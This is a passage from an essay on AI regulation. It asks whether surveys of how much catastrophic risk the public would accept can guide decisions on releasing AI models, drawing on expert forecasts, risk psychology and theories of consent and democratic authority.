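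But the spreadsheet covers only devices that fit the features in the survey. Surgeons have implanted devices for decades and know roughly what the next one might do to a patient. A new AI model may bring a danger or a benefit that nobody thought to ask about, so the regulator needs a rule for whether the company may release it before she has an answer. If it may, the company can launch quickly, before the survey is finished. If it has to wait, a slow regulator can block a useful model for months.

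## Whether people can judge a risk they cannot assess

A regulator could survey people well and combine their answers fairly, and still face the objection that people don't know enough about the risk to judge it. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how large it is, so a judgement of acceptability is only as good as the belief about the risk behind it. If a passenger refuses to fly because he thinks one plane in ten crashes, his refusal is no reason to ground the fleet. Most people's beliefs about advanced AI may be no better founded than his. Fewer than half of the participants in Meta's forum could say how AI models learn, even after a briefing and discussion. The passenger could look up how often planes crash, but there is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened. On this view, even a precise survey of acceptable AI risk only measures uninformed opinions, and a regulator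 who relies on it bases policy on them.

### Policy based on mistaken fear

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the US Supreme Court a year later, made a similar case about health risks in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). In one of his examples, a company went to court over the last stage of a toxic waste clean-up in New Hampshire, which would cost $9.3 million. The soil was already clean enough for a child to eat a little of it on 70 days a year without significant harm. Burning the soil would have raised that to 245 days, but no children played there because the site was a swamp. Breyer argued that public alarm pushes Congress to write strict laws, that agencies then make cautious guesses where the science is uncertain, and that the result feeds more alarm. He wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, partly protected from political pressure, to set priorities across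 many risks.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, developed the psychological side of the argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that when an outcome is frightening, people think about how bad it would be and forget to ask how likely it is. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Sunstein thinks a democratic government should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes, so if the public fears a trivial risk, officials should first try to inform people rather than regulate the risk as though it were large. He still thinks fear matters, since it is unpleasant in itself and can keep people from doing useful things.

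For AI, however, it isn't clear that the public is too afraid. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while members of the public said 35%. But the public seems to give extinction a higher chance than experts do. The median American in the June 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities said 15%, while AI researchers surveyed that year gave a median of 5%. The researchers' question also covered a permanent loss of human power and set no deadline. If the experts are right, the public worries too much about extinction and too little about a smaller, much more likely disaster. Sunstein's principle applies when people are wrongly calm as well as when they are wrongly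 afraid, so following it could mean stricter rules on AI than the public would ask for.

### Supplying the probability

Researchers can avoid relying on people's beliefs about the risk by using *conditional elicitation*. They state the risk as a premise and ask, for example, "if the risk were 1%, would you accept it?" Respondents set the limit, experts estimate the risk, and the regulator compares the two. Similarly, a house buyer can tell her surveyor that she will go ahead unless repairs cost more than £20,000, without knowing anything about roofs.

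Suppose Tara believes that releasing an AI system carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and she would accept at most 1% for the benefits on offer. If a pollster asks whether the company should release the system, she says no. If the true risk is 0.1%, her answer is based on a mistake, and Sunstein would tell the regulator to ignore it. The pollster could instead ask conditional questions, such as whether she would accept the release at a given level of risk. She would say no at 15% and yes at 0.1%, so the regulator can use her 1% limit even if it disagrees with her 15% estimate.

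This answers much of the objection, because people can know what they would sacrifice for a cure for cancer without understanding neural networks. But it works only if experts can give an estimate that a regulator has reason to trust, and if Tara takes the stated number seriously.

### How far experts disagree

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the late-2025 study of 272 experts, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy.

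On average, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 AI risks if governments and companies took no further measures against them. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, but none of the 24 estimates fell below 5%.

Two surveys of AI researchers asked about a worse outcome: human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyses 1,321 answers from 2023. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) covers a survey from December 2024, which the research group AI Impacts published in September 2026.

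| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | "Catastrophic" harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no deadline | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
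| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | median 10%, mean 18.3% |

Much of the variation comes from the different events. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic in the first row but not in the others. Even so, the Delphi panel seems more pessimistic than the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. Those experts thought there was a one-in-four chance that the smaller disaster, if it came by 2050, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough figure for that period:

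0.25 × 62% ≈ 16%

This figure covers AI disasters of every kind, including ones that kill only 50 people, yet it is lower than the Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone. But the panel's definition also counted intangible harms, and its members may have been unusually worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that some members had nominated themselves and that each rated only risks in their own areas of expertise.

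Individual experts also disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe, which the averages do not show. The 95% interval around the panel's average of 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, measures uncertainty in that average, not the range of answers. Among AI researchers in 2023, according to Kauk, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. In the 2024 survey, about half of the researchers gave extinction or a similar loss of power at least a 10% chance, and about a quarter gave it at least 25%. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less at the conferences it used to find researchers.

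Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. He thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys of experts. A regulator who asked several chatbots for a second opinion might therefore wrongly conclude that researchers agree.

### Where the public's limit falls

Expert disagreement doesn't matter if the public's limit lies below every estimate. Suppose people would accept a 0.01% risk from a release, and experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 10%. Even the lowest estimate is ten times the limit. If the most optimistic experts are right, the company still has to make the system safer or offer benefits for which people would accept more risk.

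However, "every estimate" can't mean every individual's estimate, because in 2023 some researchers answered 0% and others 100%, and any limit the public might choose lies between them. The regulator has to decide whose estimates are credible, perhaps by using the medians of several groups or by leaving out the most extreme tenth of answers. Otherwise, a company could turn a clear failure into a dispute by getting one very optimistic expert onto the list.

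The Australian survey offers a rough example. Its median respondent would accept about a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for very generous benefits. Both of the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for 2100 are higher, at 2% and 10%. These forecasts cover all AI for the rest of the century, so they don't show that a regulator should block the next model. For that decision, the regulator needs to know how much risk that one release adds. Blocking it might reduce the total risk very little if a competitor released a similar model the next month.

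If the public's limit lies between the risk estimates, the survey results alone can't determine whether to allow a release. Suppose the public would accept a 5% risk, and the estimate is 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. A regulator who thinks the two are equally likely gets an average risk of 6% and blocks the release. If she puts the chance of slow progress at 70%, the average is 4.4% and she approves it. Her decision depends on a forecast about technology, on which the public has no special insight.

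The regulator could always use the highest credible estimate, but that would give the most pessimistic group of experts a veto. She could also wait, because the institute's scenarios concern progress up to 2030 and part of this disagreement should resolve within a few years, but people would miss the benefits in the meantime.

It may be better to tell respondents that half of a group of experts puts the risk at 2% and the other half at 10%, and ask whether they would accept that risk. Someone who accepts a known risk of 6% might refuse this one. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described how people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with an unknown mixture, even when they can choose which colour to bet on. Ana would call this preference irrational, but how cautious to be when experts disagree is partly a question of values, and the public can answer it without knowing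 which experts are right.

### When nobody has a good number

Some specialists think nobody can give a meaningful probability of an AI catastrophe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, replying that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. The biologist and computer scientist Eric Xing doubted one of the main scenarios, in which an AI system designs a virus and has it made, because so many steps have to succeed in the right order.

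Khlaaf's objection applies to low estimates too. Nobody can soon disprove a forecast of 0.01% either, so a company can't use her argument to show that its model is safe. The Delphi study says that risks with no historical record are especially hard to calibrate, and it describes its figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. If the figures show only what experts believe, a regulator may know that the public would accept a 1% risk and still have no real-world frequency to compare it with.

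Sometimes she needs only to know which side of a line the risk is on. In the earlier example, a release would save 50 lives but might help someone kill 100,000 people. For Ana, the two sides balance at

50 ÷ 100,000 = 1 in 2,000

If experts can't tell whether the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000 or one in a million, a person can still approve an AI release as long as both are below the highest chance she would accept. She can't decide this way when the plausible range includes chances above and below that limit. The approach also fails for extinction if she counts everyone who would never be born, because the loss is then so large that almost any probability would be too high.

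Sunstein criticizes public fear, but he proposes an exception when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. He thinks it can then make sense to choose the policy that avoids the worst outcome, as long as the policy doesn't cost too much or create grave dangers of its own. Fischhoff mentions the option of demanding larger benefits from a technology that scientists understand poorly. The extra benefit would be a reserve against unpleasant surprises, and requiring it would give developers a reason to pay for better research. He adds that a society might equally choose to be neutral towards uncertainty, to avoid discouraging new technologies.

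Surveys could ask people whether a company should have to prove that its system is safe, or whether its critics should have to show that it is dangerous. They could also ask people to judge conditions that inspectors can check, such as whether the company can shut the system down within an hour. Respondents could answer these questions without inventing a probability, though their answers wouldn't produce a numerical limit.

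### Numbers that people don't believe

A respondent may read "suppose the risk is 1%" and not believe it. Suppose Uma thinks the real risk of advanced AI is 15% and would accept at most 5%. When a survey tells her to assume 1%, she treats that figure as one more opinion and settles on the average of the two:

(1% + 15%) ÷ 2 = 8%

This is above her limit, so she refuses. She would refuse even if the survey gave the risk as zero, because she would still assume 7.5%. In the results she appears to accept no risk at all. Victor has the same limit of 5% but thinks AI is harmless. If the survey gives the risk as 8%, he assumes 4% and accepts. The two differ only in how dangerous they believe AI is, but the researchers would conclude that they have very different values.

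There is some evidence that people doubt the risk figures they are given. In the study by Liu, Wang and Vincent, lower trust explained why people accepted less risk from self-driving cars than from equally safe human-driven ones. This doubt can be reasonable, since a company that wants to sell its model has a reason to report a low figure.

Researchers can test for disbelief by asking people afterwards what they think the real risk is. If those with higher private estimates refuse more often at the same stated risk, they may not be accepting the premise, although people with low limits may also have higher estimates for other reasons. Researchers can also describe the same risk and benefit for an unnamed technology. Uma has no private estimate for that, so her answer should be closer to her real limit. But it would leave out any objection she has to AI in particular, such as a dislike of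 handing important decisions to machines.

A survey can avoid stating a risk figure by asking people to compare their own estimate of the risk with the most they would accept. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a survey of American national security professionals, most of whom thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate to continue pursuing global leadership in AI. The survey had 111 respondents (Mauro, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and support from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. This kind of question gives respondents no figure to disbelieve, but their answers again mix beliefs about the size of the risk with values about how much is acceptable.

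### What expert measures leave out

Slovic, whose early work with Fischhoff compared lay and expert ratings of nuclear power, argues that experts' measures of risk contain values as well as facts. In a 1999 article he gives the example of American coal mining between 1950 and 1970. Deaths per tonne of coal fell while deaths per miner rose slightly, so mining became safer by one measure and more dangerous by the other. Both figures are accurate, and more data will not show which is the right one to use. A government that cares mainly about the coal supply might choose deaths per tonne, and a trade union would probably choose deaths per miner.

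Experts also make a value judgment whenever they add up deaths. Counting every death equally ignores whether the victims took the risk willingly, while counting lost years of life gives a child's death more weight than a pensioner's. Lay people who call a technology risky because it threatens future generations, or because nobody asked the people exposed to it, may know the expected death toll well and still think that other things matter. Slovic concludes that the public's idea of risk is often richer than the experts' and reflects legitimate concerns that technical assessments omit.

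The Delphi study's scale puts a permanent authoritarian regime on the same level as a million deaths, although the researchers suggest that 100 million might be a closer match. The panel's estimate of an 18% chance of catastrophe from the concentration of power therefore depends partly on how bad the experts think dictatorship is. If the public rates it differently, this seemingly factual estimate will contain a value judgement that people never made.

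Slovic's argument doesn't show that every lay reaction deserves weight. Someone may dread a technology because she values her children's future, or because she saw a frightening film and greatly overestimates the danger. Fischhoff, who helped discover the importance of dread, leaves open whether a government should demand more safety from a technology because people dread it. He suggests that an agency that can't legally consider such feelings could keep "two sets of books", one with only the factors the law allows and one with everything citizens care about.

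### When values shape beliefs

The legal scholar Dan Kahan, who has worked with Slovic, goes further and argues that people's values influence which facts they believe. People tend to accept claims about danger that fit their view of how society should work, and he calls this *cultural cognition*. Because admitting that industry is dangerous would invite restrictions on it, those who favour markets and clear lines of authority are inclined to doubt the danger, while those who favour equality and collective action are inclined to believe in it.

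In an experiment published in 2009, Kahan and colleagues asked more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about. Among those given no further information, people with different values had similar opinions on its risks and benefits. They disagreed more among those who first read the same balanced information. In a later study of about 1,500 Americans, disagreement about the dangers of climate change was widest among people with the best scientific and numerical skills. In another experiment, people were more likely to recognise a scientist with impressive qualifications as an expert if his conclusions matched their own outlook.

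These findings are a reason to listen to the public. If people fear a technology because of what they want society to be like, an official who dismisses their fear as a factual mistake also dismisses their view of society. Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues made this criticism of Sunstein in their 2006 review of his book *Laws of Fear*. Someone who overestimates the danger of an AI model may be objecting to a few companies deciding everybody's future, and better information about the model wouldn't address that objection.

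They also make it much harder to leave facts to experts and values to everyone else. Experts have political outlooks too, which may make some estimates more believable to them. Tara's values may influence both the limit she sets and which expert she trusts to say whether the risk is above it. If her side of politics comes to see AI as a threat, she may reject a low estimate no matter how carefully researchers produced it. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is developing too fast could be an early sign of this, though the polls can't show whether the two groups disagree about the facts.

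Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that a false belief isn't a good basis for policy just because culture helped to produce it. That seems right. If someone opposes a model because she thinks it can launch nuclear missiles, and it can't, the regulator should tell her that it can't, whatever values made the claim attractive to her. But the regulator should also ask whether she would still object once she knew.

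Conditional questions are therefore still useful, though they separate facts from values less completely than they appear to. Researchers can have experts with different political reputations vouch for the same stated probability. In a study of attitudes to the HPV vaccine, Kahan and colleagues found that people with different values disagreed less when advocates argued for positions their audience didn't expect from them. If acceptance of a stated 1% risk still differs between political groups when such experts vouch for the figure, a difference in values becomes a more likely explanation.

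### Having a say and giving consent

Even if lay people judged risk very badly, they might still have a right to take part in the decision. Because a surgeon understands surgery and his patient doesn't, he has to explain the operation to her, but he still needs her agreement before he operates. A common principle in democratic theory is also that everyone affected by a decision should have some say in it. The Delphi panel rated AI users and other affected people as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks, but as only minimally or moderately responsible for dealing with most of them. One panellist wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risk.

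A survey can give people a say without obtaining their consent. If 700 of 1,000 respondents accept a risk, 300 have refused it and everybody outside the sample has said nothing. The 700 haven't really consented either, since they answered a question about an imaginary case and may never learn that anyone acted on their answers. At most, a survey can show what people would agree to if someone asked them properly. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments from hypothetical agreement in political theory on the ground that a hypothetical contract is not a contract.

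Requiring real consent from everyone would be unworkable, though, because every driver puts pedestrians at some risk and a single objector could close the roads. Fischhoff compares imposing risk to the compulsory purchase of land. A government may take someone's field for a road over her objection, but it must pay a fair price so that she isn't left worse off. He thinks it may similarly impose some risk on people in return for enough benefit. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a related test, under which people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic comes close to passing this test, because most people both drive and walk. A farmer who gains nothing from AI, but would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else, has a good reason to say that the system isn't fair to him.

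Majority rule doesn't remove his complaint. People who lose a vote on taxes can usually accept the result because they may win a later vote and reverse it, but a minority that dies in a catastrophe after losing a vote never gets that chance. This is a reason to require more than a bare majority for risks of irreversible harm, whatever rule a regulator uses for smaller risks.

Foreigners usually have no vote at all. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Foreigners could still be harmed if someone with access misused the models, and no foreign public had a vote on whether Anthropic should build them. A survey in many countries could at least record how much risk those people would accept.

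Future people can't answer a survey, so someone has to speak for them. Wales has a commissioner whose job is to press public bodies to consider future generations. An official like this can argue that a risk is unfair to people who aren't born yet, but can't consent to it for them.

### Legislatures and agencies

Defenders of elected bodies would say that representation exists to deal with these problems. On their view, a legislature's authority comes from elections, not from how well voters or legislators understand AI. Legislators have to give reasons in public, hear from minorities, weigh AI against other uses of money and attention, and answer to voters if things go wrong, and they can change a limit that turns out badly. Someone who ticks "accept" in an online survey does none of this. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays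 them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. A modern legislator could say the same about a poll on catastrophic risk.

This is a strong argument against deciding by survey, but a weaker one against using surveys as evidence. Voters seldom choose candidates for their views on AI, so election results are little guide to how much risk voters would accept. Legislatures answer only to the living citizens of one country, so like surveys they leave out foreigners and future people. A legislature also has authority only over decisions it actually makes, and for now, companies may in practice make the decision if it is left to elected bodies. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert saw a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

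Defenders of expert agencies start from Breyer's worry that legislators react to the latest scare. An agency can compare risks across industries, employ specialists and apply the same standard to popular and unpopular technologies. It can do so with democratic authority if a legislature has given it the task and courts can check its work. Few people want a public vote on other technical safety standards, such as how much weight a bridge must carry.

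Engineers can test a bridge, and people mostly agree that it shouldn't collapse. But an agency overseeing AI would have to decide how much danger is worth a cure for cancer, and technical training doesn't answer that. Its staff can't simply guess what the public would say, either. Fischhoff points out that risk professionals disagree about what the public wants, and that their lives are too different from most people's for them to know. He also thinks that people care as much about how officials make a decision as about the result, so even an excellent analysis can't replace a political process that people accept.

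In his proposal, the analysis can shift the burden of proof. If a technology fails a standard based on citizens' values, its developer has to offer people a better deal or explain why it deserves an exception. If it passes, its opponents have to explain why it should meet a stricter standard. An agency or legislature could treat a well-tested public limit on AI risk the same way. It could still allow a release above the limit, but it would have to give its reasons in public and take responsibility for the decision.
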